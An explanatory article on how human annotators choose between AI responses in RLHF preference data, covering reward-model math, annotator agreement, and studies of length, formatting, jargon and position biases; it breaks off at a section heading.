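# What causes annotators to prefer one AI response over another

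## What a preference label is and how a reward model learns from it

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions well, partly using human judgement. People called annotators read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the record of each choice is a preference label. Developers use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score. They then adjust the assistant so that it produces responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

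The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that became standard around the release of ChatGPT. Developers trained the assistant on roughly 10,000 example answers, built a reward model from comparisons for up to 100,000 prompts, and then trained the assistant against the reward model's scores. Recipes have since grown longer. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer with a program and reward the assistant directly. A program can't check whether a story is engaging in the same way, so developers still rely on preference labels for this kind of work.

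An annotator may choose a response because it is more accurate or merely longer, or because they are tired or don't know the subject well enough to notice a mistake. The reward model usually receives the choice without the reason, so anyone who wants to know what an assistant has learned to aim for has to find out why annotators chose as they did.

### One comparison from start to finish

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA published a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons and the instructions used to create it, which makes the procedure unusually easy to follow. They took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, two different models from a set of 17 each wrote a response.

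In one example from the guidelines, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 says Spain won on July 13th in Munich. Response 2 says England won on July 14th in Berlin. Response 1 gets the date and city wrong. Response 2 gets only the winner wrong, but that is all the user asked about. Annotators should rank Response 1 higher because the guidelines are based on the overall impact of the mistakes, not their number. Annotators may check facts with a search engine but not with an AI tool.

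Before choosing, the annotator rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Then comes the preference itself, on a scale with six steps:

- −3, −2, −1: Response 1 is much better, better, or slightly better
- 1, 2, 3: Response 2 is slightly better, better, or much better

The Euro 2024 pair would probably get a −2, since the guidelines reserve "much better" for larger differences, such as when one answer is entirely correct and the other has a major mistake. Annotators can instead choose "neither response is valid" when both responses are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. They also write a sentence or two to justify their choice.

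The scale has no zero, so annotators can't mark a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explained that they left out a tie option in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor of this dataset, to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Under the guidelines for both datasets, annotators who still see a tie should prefer the shorter response. Some of the "slightly better" labels may therefore reflect NVIDIA's rule rather than the annotator's own preference.

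Three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 annotators in total across 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the relevant language for languages other than English. The requirements for general prompts were lower.

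The team then merged the individual choices into one label per pair. They dropped any pair that even one annotator had called invalid, kept the three choices closest to each other, and discarded the pair if those three still lay more than two steps apart. Wang and colleagues give the example of four annotators who answer −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four steps, so the pair is discarded. Otherwise, the label is the average of the three choices, rounded to a whole number. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 show a two-to-one majority for a slight preference, but they average to about −0.3, which rounds to 0, and the team left pairs labeled 0 out of reward model training.

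### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Each response has a score, *r*, and the chance that an annotator chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The difference, *r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>, is the margin. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the margin, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

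Suppose that 70% of annotators choose A. Turning the formula round gives the margin as the natural logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = \ln 2.33 \approx 0.85$$

The table does the same for other choice rates. Its last column gives the chance that two annotators agree if they choose independently and have the same chance of choosing A.

| Share choosing A | Margin | Chance that two annotators agree |
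|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 52% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 98% |

In practice developers do not work out margins pair by pair. They take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until its scores fit the labels. Fit here has an exact meaning. For each label, with *r*<sub>c</sub> the score of the chosen response and *r*<sub>r</sub> the score of the rejected one, the loss is

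$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}$$

The loss for a preference label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. Training lowers the average loss over all labels.

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer response A and three prefer response B. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, a margin of 0, the loss is 0.69 on every label. With a margin of 0.85 in favour of A, the loss is 0.36 on each label for A and 1.20 on each label for B, an average of 0.61. With a margin of 3, the loss falls to 0.05 on each label for A but rises to 3.05 on each label for B, and the average rises to 0.95. The average is lowest at a margin of 0.85, where the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A matches the 70% who did. A reward model trained on every individual choice can therefore learn how divided the annotators were.

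Merging the votes changes the best margin. If three annotators each have a 70% chance of choosing A, and the developers keep only the majority verdict, A wins 78% of the time and the best margin rises from 0.85 to 1.29, even though the responses are the same. When a pair has only one merged label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. The margin stays limited because the same model must also score thousands of other pairs, and because developers usually stop after a single pass through the data.

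The loss can also take into account how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the right response, a model trained with this weighted loss scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for the plain loss. The reward models for HelpSteer3-Preference also use the weighted loss.

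### What can cause a choice

The possible causes fall into three groups: features of the responses, conditions of the task, and traits of the annotator.

Features of the responses include accuracy, relevance, length, layout, tone and confidence. Wang and colleagues searched annotators' written justifications for words related to some of these features. About 49% mentioned correctness, about 50% clarity or structure, and 31% length or detail. An annotator can prefer an answer because it is longer but write that it is "more accurate", so these counts show the reasons annotators think they had, which may not be what caused their preferences.

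Task conditions are the circumstances in which an annotator compares two responses, including the order of the responses, the wording of the question, the time available, the pay, whether ties are allowed, and the training a vendor gives. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those from Translated's annotators cluster around the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, were easier and produced closer pairs. The code prompts came from the same older collection, but Scale AI's annotators gave firm verdicts on those too. This slightly favors the training explanation, though code differs from multilingual conversation in too many ways to be sure.

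An annotator's traits are their knowledge, values, language, habits and taste. Recruitment determines which traits the annotators have, often as a side effect. Annotators in the United States make up 57% of the general subset but 25% of the code subset, where annotators in India make up 20% and those in Egypt 15%. A difference between the two sets of labels could come from the subject, the guidelines (code annotators also had to consider comments and coding style) or the annotators themselves.

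Each group of causes needs a different kind of experiment. To test a feature, a researcher changes only that feature in one response. To test a condition, the researcher keeps the responses the same and changes the condition. To test a trait, the researcher gives the same responses and task to different people. Causes from different groups can also act together, as when a hurried annotator treats length as a sign of effort.

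### Random and systematic error

RLHF assumes that the annotator has a preference and that the task records it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state this assumption and consider it reasonable when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, their views are stable, and the interface does not distort those views. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, but they doubt that a stable preference always exists on contested questions of value.

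Even where the assumption holds, labels contain mistakes, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for one kind, random error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that the difference between two scores varies randomly around its true value, following a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. In this derivation, an annotator sees the true difference plus random noise, which sometimes favors A and sometimes B. When the noise favors the worse response by more than the true difference, the annotator prefers that response.

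This is random error, which favours no kind of response. Over many labels, the better response still comes out ahead, but by a smaller margin. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, a 70% choice rate drops to 68% and the margin from 0.85 to 0.75. For many purposes this does little harm, because a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, as Sun and Shen (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

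Systematic error favours one kind of response. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time. After 100 labels, the margin of uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so the preference could easily be chance. After 10,000 labels, the margin is about one point, and the preference is clearly not chance. The extra labels do not correct the error, and the reward model will learn to score the longer response 0.20 higher.

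An advantage of that size can reverse the order. Suppose the short response is actually better by 0.08, enough to win 52% of unbiased comparisons. If a bias towards length adds 0.20 to the long response's score, the long response leads by 0.12. The Bradley–Terry model does not correct for this bias. In RLHF, it assumes that annotators' preferences amount to scores "centered at the real scores" of the responses (*Inverse-RLignment*, 2024), but a bias that annotators share shifts the centre away from those real scores.

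Whether a leaning counts as an error depends on what the developers want the labels to measure. If users do value longer answers, the extra 0.20 belongs in the score. Variation that looks like noise can also be systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and split the annotators by how consistently they rated similar prompts. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so averaging everyone together would not have cancelled the inconsistency. The dataset contains ratings rather than choices between pairs, and the result doesn't establish which half was right.

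### How often annotators agree

Published agreement rates vary widely, partly because the tasks do. At the upper end, *TaP* (2025) reports that human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 sampled comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), at least three experts, each with a master's degree or higher, compared each pair of long research reports, and the majority verdict became the label. Agreement was harder to reach because the team kept only strong, closely matched reports. A modest agreement rate can still occur when there is a clear preference. If 80% of annotators would choose the same response, two annotators picked at random agree only 68% of the time, as the table above shows.

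Annotators agree less often when they have more labels to choose from. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose from four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would have produced full agreement on only 6%. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons from the MultiPref dataset, which used a five-point scale that allowed ties, and found that two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of them.

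Much of this disagreement is about whether either response is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie while the other picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement.) The researchers had first removed a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others, which inflates the figure somewhat.

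Filtering of this kind can greatly raise measured agreement. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on HelpSteer2-Preference with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The raw choices scored 0.489. Keeping the three closest choices per pair and dropping pairs on which annotators still disagreed widely raised the score to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose choices averaged to zero raised it to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference scored 0.890 after similar filtering of outlying choices and disputed pairs. The figure from before filtering describes how much the annotators agreed, so it is the one to look for when a dataset's documentation reports agreement near 0.9.

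## Measuring which features of a response win choices

Agreement between annotators doesn't show why they chose a response, since they could all be reacting to its length. Researchers have two main ways to find out which features affect annotators' choices. They can run a regression on existing responses, measuring features such as word count or the number of lists and estimating how much each one adds to a response's chance of being chosen. They can also use edited pairs, changing one feature of a response and asking annotators to choose between the original and the edited version.

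A regression on existing preference data needs no new labels and covers responses as assistants write them. It can show that a feature is correlated with being chosen, but not that annotators chose a response because of it. Edited pairs can show that a feature causes the preference, as long as the edit changes only that feature. However, each feature tested needs new annotations, and the edited text may not resemble anything an assistant would write.

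### How length can take the credit for detail

Suppose annotators care only about detail. They choose the more detailed response 80% of the time, and pick at random when the two are equally detailed. Longer responses usually contain more detail, so 1,000 pairs might divide up like this:

| | Pairs | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response has more detail | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| Equal detail | 300 | 150 (50%) |
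| Shorter response has more detail | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 650 (65%) |

Length has no effect on annotators' choices in this example, but a researcher who measures only length would see what looks like a strong preference for it, because the longer response wins 65% of the time (a margin of 0.62 in log-odds). If the researcher also measures detail and includes both features, the regression correctly gives detail a weight of 1.39 and length a weight of zero.

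Controlling for detail works only if the measure of detail is accurate. Suppose the researcher's software misses half the real differences and records those pairs as equally detailed. The "equal" group then grows from 300 pairs to 650, and the longer response wins 400 of them, or 62%. Length appears to matter again, even though the researcher has controlled for detail.

Editing avoids the problem if the editor changes only the response's length. Annotators would then choose the longer version 50% of the time. But if the editor also adds a useful example, annotators would choose the longer version 80% of the time, and the experiment would have the same error as the regression.

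### How leaderboards adjust for style

The simplest regressions of this kind run on public leaderboards. Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, using one score for each AI model rather than one for each response. Its operators introduced an adjustment for style in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which adds four terms to the formula:

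$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here β is a model's score, each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature of style, and each γ is that feature's weight. The four features are length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages in Markdown, the markup that chat sites turn into formatted text. To get *z*, the operators divide the difference by the total for both answers and then rescale it. A difference of 20 tokens is therefore 2% of the total for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33% for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

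| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A weight of 0.249 means that when two equally strong models give answers with the same formatting, an answer one unit longer on the rescaled measure wins about 56% of the time. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the original weight on lists partly reflected length, just as the apparent effect of length reflected detail in the example above.

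The adjustment lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the overall ranking and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and it raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard inside its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that, before any adjustment, a response won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. After Scale AI adjusted for length, Markdown and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

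Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but accepts that something the regression leaves out could explain the pattern. For example, slower models may give better answers in ways that none of the three features measures.

Arena has kept changing its formula. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the default ranking for search assistants has had no style adjustment since August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 the site began to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It added one term for an advantage to the response on the left and another for an advantage to models from the same company as the earlier replies. It has also introduced a control for emotional tone, the subject of a post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues,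 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

All of these adjustments can remove differences in quality along with differences in style. In the 1,000-pair example, a leaderboard that measured only length would count the whole 0.62 as style and lower a model's score for giving useful detail. LMSYS similarly points out that a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It called its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

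### Finding features that nobody listed

Leaderboard operators can adjust only for features they thought to measure. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find features without listing them first in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They applied it to seven preference datasets, including votes from LMArena, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions.

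The method turns each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but people can't read it. The method therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference using only about four of its 32 features. This limit pushes each feature to represent one recognisable contrast, such as "uses emojis".

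The features don't have names yet, so for each one the researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is strong and ask it how the responses differ. They then have another language model mark which response better fits that description in up to 300 further pairs, and they keep the feature only if these marks correlate reliably with the feature's actual values.

The last step is a regression on the preference labels:

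$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)}}$$

where *z* is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the gap in predicted wins between responses that have more of the feature and responses that have less of it, at equal length.

Movva and colleagues call the features that differ within response pairs "measurable preferences" and the ones that predict labels "expressed preferences". Annotators for two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ mostly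 in content, such as practical steps versus advice about mindset. If a dataset shows no preference for some quality, annotators may not care about it, or they may never have seen two responses that differed in it. Developers can check whether the responses differ in that quality before paying for labels, because measurable preferences depend only on the responses.

The table gives some of the expressed preferences. HH-RLHF is a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness from the AI company Anthropic.

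| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Advises directly instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
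| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

If the gap is centred on 50%, a change of −31 means a response that refuses wins about 35% of the time, and a change of +19 means a formatted response wins about 60%. When the researchers read the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals, the model that refused was usually right to refuse a toxic request, and the winning response often contained unsafe content. HH-RLHF annotators showed the opposite preference and marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. Flippant jokes also help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets trains on conflicting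 labels.

In the regression, bringing up sustainability is associated with a drop of 34 points. The examples suggest that this is because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the responses that mentioned it were off topic. A reader could easily misinterpret the drop as hostility to environmental concerns, but three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

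An average can also hide a minority of annotators with the opposite preference. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

The features capture a good part, but not all, of what annotators respond to. They predict choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that uses the full text. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. Their explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

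The regression controls for length but not for which model wrote each response. If stronger models also use more Markdown, the regression attributes some of the effect of their better answers to formatting. LMSYS's regression gives every model its own score, which removes much of this effect, and its weights on formatting were small. The two analyses also use different data and measure formatting differently, which may explain some of the gap between their results. Still, +19 probably overstates the effect of Markdown by itself. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of their features cause choices, and that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it causes them.

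### What ratings reward and what people say they want

Asking annotators what they value would take less work. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used the PRISM dataset to test how far the answers can be trusted. PRISM's annotators first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the annotator rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people living in 35 countries.

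The data are ratings rather than choices, but the researchers compared only responses with the same prompt and annotator. They controlled for which model wrote each response and where the response appeared on the screen. The table shows how the rating changes when a response has one standard deviation more of a feature than the others in its conversation.

| Feature | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
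| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

An annotator's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points. Length had the largest weight of the twelve features tested, and the survey had no question about it. Model identity and response position accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

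In later turns, annotators rated two responses from the same model, and the weight on length fell from 5.56 to 1.84. Part of the higher weight may therefore reflect differences between models that the features missed. Some of the drop could also be because follow-up messages differ from opening prompts.

The priorities annotators stated beforehand barely predicted how they rated the text. Chen and colleagues matched each attribute in the survey with a feature they could count, such as numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". Annotators who cared more about an attribute gave its matching feature only 0.09 points of extra weight on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

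People may still have reported their priorities accurately, because some of the counts were poor measures of the intended attributes. The density of numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual a response seemed to annotators, while longer responses did seem more factual. When the researchers replaced the counts with other annotators' impressions of each model, they found that people who valued an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others had found strong on it, by 0.93 points on average.

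Annotators' comments on particular conversations were a better guide to how much length swayed their choices than the survey of the qualities they value. At least 7% of annotators asked for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones, and the true shares are probably higher, because the software caught only about a fifth of such requests. Annotators who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

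### Editing a response without changing anything else

Researchers can make an edited pair by asking a language model to change one thing in a response, but the model usually also makes other changes, such as correcting spelling, smoothing the grammar and tidying the layout. Annotators may react to any of these.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solved much of this problem by rewriting twice. They demonstrated the method with a feature that should not matter at all, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite a review so that it began with a consonant, and to rewrite the result so that it began with a vowel again. A reward model scored all three versions of one review:

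| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o fixed the original's typos without being asked, and the reward model scores text with typos lower. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because neither has typos.

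The general procedure takes a response *y* that has the feature, removes the feature, and puts it back. The researcher then discards the original and compares the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect} = R(\text{feature restored}) - R(\text{feature removed})$$

where *R* is the score. For a response that lacks the feature, the researcher adds it first and then removes it. The two directions can give different answers, since shortening a long response may matter more or less than lengthening a short one, so it is worth reporting both.

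The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's accidental changes are the same, on average, whether it is adding the feature or removing it. The second is that those changes have the same effect on the score whether or not the feature is present. Typo correction fits the first assumption well, because GPT-4o fixes nearly all typos whether it is adding or removing the feature. The assumption is harder to meet when the feature is length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, and a model asked to shorten it may cut facts. Detail then rises and falls with length, and the second rewrite cannot cancel the difference. The best protection is to read a sample of the pairs and check for added or missing information.

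Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models, not people. They found that simply comparing the average scores of longer and shorter responses greatly exaggerated the effect of length, and concluded that much of the "length bias" reported for reward models may come from such comparisons. A researcher can apply the method to annotators by showing them the two rewrites and asking which is better.

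### What annotators choose when one feature changes

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness on choices. They had GPT-4o answer short questions, then made 100 pairs of responses for each feature by rewriting each answer twice. For length, they told GPT-4o to make the answer longer without changing anything else, then to shorten the result, again without changing anything else.

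For every feature except vagueness, the annotators were fluent English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, recruited through the research platform Prolific. All had passed the platform's test for AI tasks. Three annotators judged each pair and could call it a tie, and the majority decided. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs because these came from questions about language technology, which need specialist knowledge.

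Annotators chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, the version with more jargon in 20.9%, and the sycophantic version about half the time. They chose vague answers much less often than reward models did, but they chose answers structured as lists about as often as the reward models, which favoured them 89.5% of the time. Across all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with being chosen, with an average correlation of −0.12.

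The longer version won 30 (33.7%) of the 89 pairs left after the researchers set aside ties and three-way splits. That is clearly below half, but with so few pairs the true figure could easily be 25% or 43%. Majority voting also exaggerates a preference, as it does in merged preference labels. If the three annotators voted independently, each chose the longer version about 39% of the time. The published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, so their dislike of the longer versions was far from universal.

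The instructions for the rewrites also affect what the results mean. One of the paper's examples turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a much longer one full of phrases such as "muscular fortification". Annotators who reject that version are rejecting padding, and they might welcome an extra paragraph if it were informative. For jargon, GPT-4o wrote one version for technical readers and the other for the general public, and most of the annotators were presumably from the general public. Doctors comparing answers to a medical question might choose differently.

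### Making the weaker answer the longer one

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared pairs of answers to thirty legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or summarising a court order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in quality. The lawyers preferred the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the result could reflect either quality or length.

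To separate the two, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. They kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one that exceeded the excellent answer's length by as much as the original had fallen short of it. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version would have about 2,000. The instructions on quality stayed the same.

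In the first round, the lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs. When the weaker answer was longer, they chose the excellent one in only 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a part that does not, *Q*. They assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

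Subtracting one equation from the other gives *L* = 0.133, which leaves *Q* = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage, although the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

Claude wrote new answers instead of padding the old ones, so some of the answers that were supposed to be weaker may have improved, since a longer legal analysis may cover more risks and exceptions. The researchers acknowledge this and do not call the 66% a length bias. Another result does suggest that the lawyers partly used length as a shortcut. In the original comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time when the length difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They seem to have noticed which answer was longer but paid little attention to how much longer it was.

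### Why the two methods disagree

The results from edited and existing pairs differ most clearly for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 existing pairs from a large collection used to train reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, the response with jargon won 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the edited pairs. One possible reason is that technical terms in existing responses often come with expertise and a precise answer, while GPT-4o added only the terms to the edited responses. The researchers also suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is the only difference between two responses. The prompts and annotators differed too, so these results don't show how much each reason contributed.

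The same reasoning explains why longer responses did better in the PRISM ratings but worse on Prolific. Real responses are longer for many reasons, including extra facts, worked examples and repetition, and a regression averages over all of them. The Prolific annotators saw mainly added wording. The lawyers' experiment falls between the two, because the researchers controlled the length of each new answer but let Claude choose the content.

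A regression can also hide a real cause. Suppose headings help readers find the answer, and annotators choose the response they find clearer. If a researcher adds annotators' ratings of clarity to the regression, the estimated effect of headings falls to about zero, even though the headings made the response clearer. Researchers should control for things that happen to accompany a feature, such as the strength of the model that wrote the response, but not for the feature's effects.

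A regression on annotators' labels is the better way to predict what a reward model will learn from them, since the reward model learns from the same correlations. Researchers need edited pairs to judge whether annotators are making a mistake, because that depends on what caused their choices.

Separating the effect of length from that of detail requires more than a single edited pair. A better design uses four versions of each response: the original, one with padding, one with a useful fact added in few words, and one with both. Comparing the original with the padded version isolates the effect of length, and comparing it with the version that adds only the fact isolates the effect of detail. The fourth version shows whether padding matters less when the response also includes the added fact.

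The number of judgements limits how small a preference such a test can detect. A researcher needs about 780 independent judgements per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 judgements, the preference would have to be about 64%.

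## Testing for effects of position, order and question wording

An annotator's choice can depend on where a response appears, which response they read first, or how the question is worded. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Annotators' written justifications are therefore unlikely to reveal a position effect, so researchers have to vary the order of the responses to find one.

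### Adding position to the Bradley–Terry model

The test is to show responses in both orders and add one term, *b*, to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2+b)}}$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> is the score of the response that comes first and *r*<sub>2</sub> is the score of the other. A positive *b* means coming first helps a response, and a negative *b* means it hurts.

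Suppose annotators choose response A 70% of the time when it comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.201. Position helps A in one order and hurts it by the same amount in the other:

$$(r_A-r_B)+b=0.847 \qquad\qquad (r_A-r_B)-b=0.201$$

Adding the equations gives a quality difference of 0.52, and subtracting them gives a *b* of 0.32. Without the position effect, A would win about 63% of the time. If the two responses were equally good, the one shown first would win 58% of the time.

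The table shows what a researcher would conclude about the same two responses under different designs.

| Design | Share choosing A | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|
| A always comes first | 70% | 0.85 |
| A always comes second | 55% | 0.20 |
| Both orders equally often, no position term | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| Both orders equally often, with position term | 70% and 55% | 0.52 |

If the responses are always shown in the same order, collecting more labels cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of quality. This problem arose by accident in *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well language models understand persuasion. The researchers checked whether people and models favoured the first or second option, but the correct answer came second in most of the items that people saw. The researchers acknowledge that people who chose the second option may have done so because it was correct.

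Counterbalancing stops position from favouring either response, but it shrinks the margin slightly, from 0.52 to 0.51. Coming first raises A's share by about 7 points, from 63% to 70%, while coming second lowers it by about 8, so the average falls just below 63%. The shrinkage grows quickly as the position effect increases. If *b* were 1.8, A would win 91% of the time when shown first and 22% when shown second, and the pooled margin would be only 0.26.

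All pairs share the same *b*, so it can be estimated by randomising the order, recording it and fitting the term to the whole dataset, without showing annotators every pair in both orders. Most preference datasets have far more than the 780 or so labels needed to detect a 55% preference for one position, and the usual obstacle is that nobody saved the order.

A single *b* will also be close to zero if half the annotators lean towards the first response and half towards the second, even though these position effects still shrink the margins. If each annotator has labelled enough pairs, the researcher can estimate a separate *b* for each one.

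### Counting repeated choices of the same position

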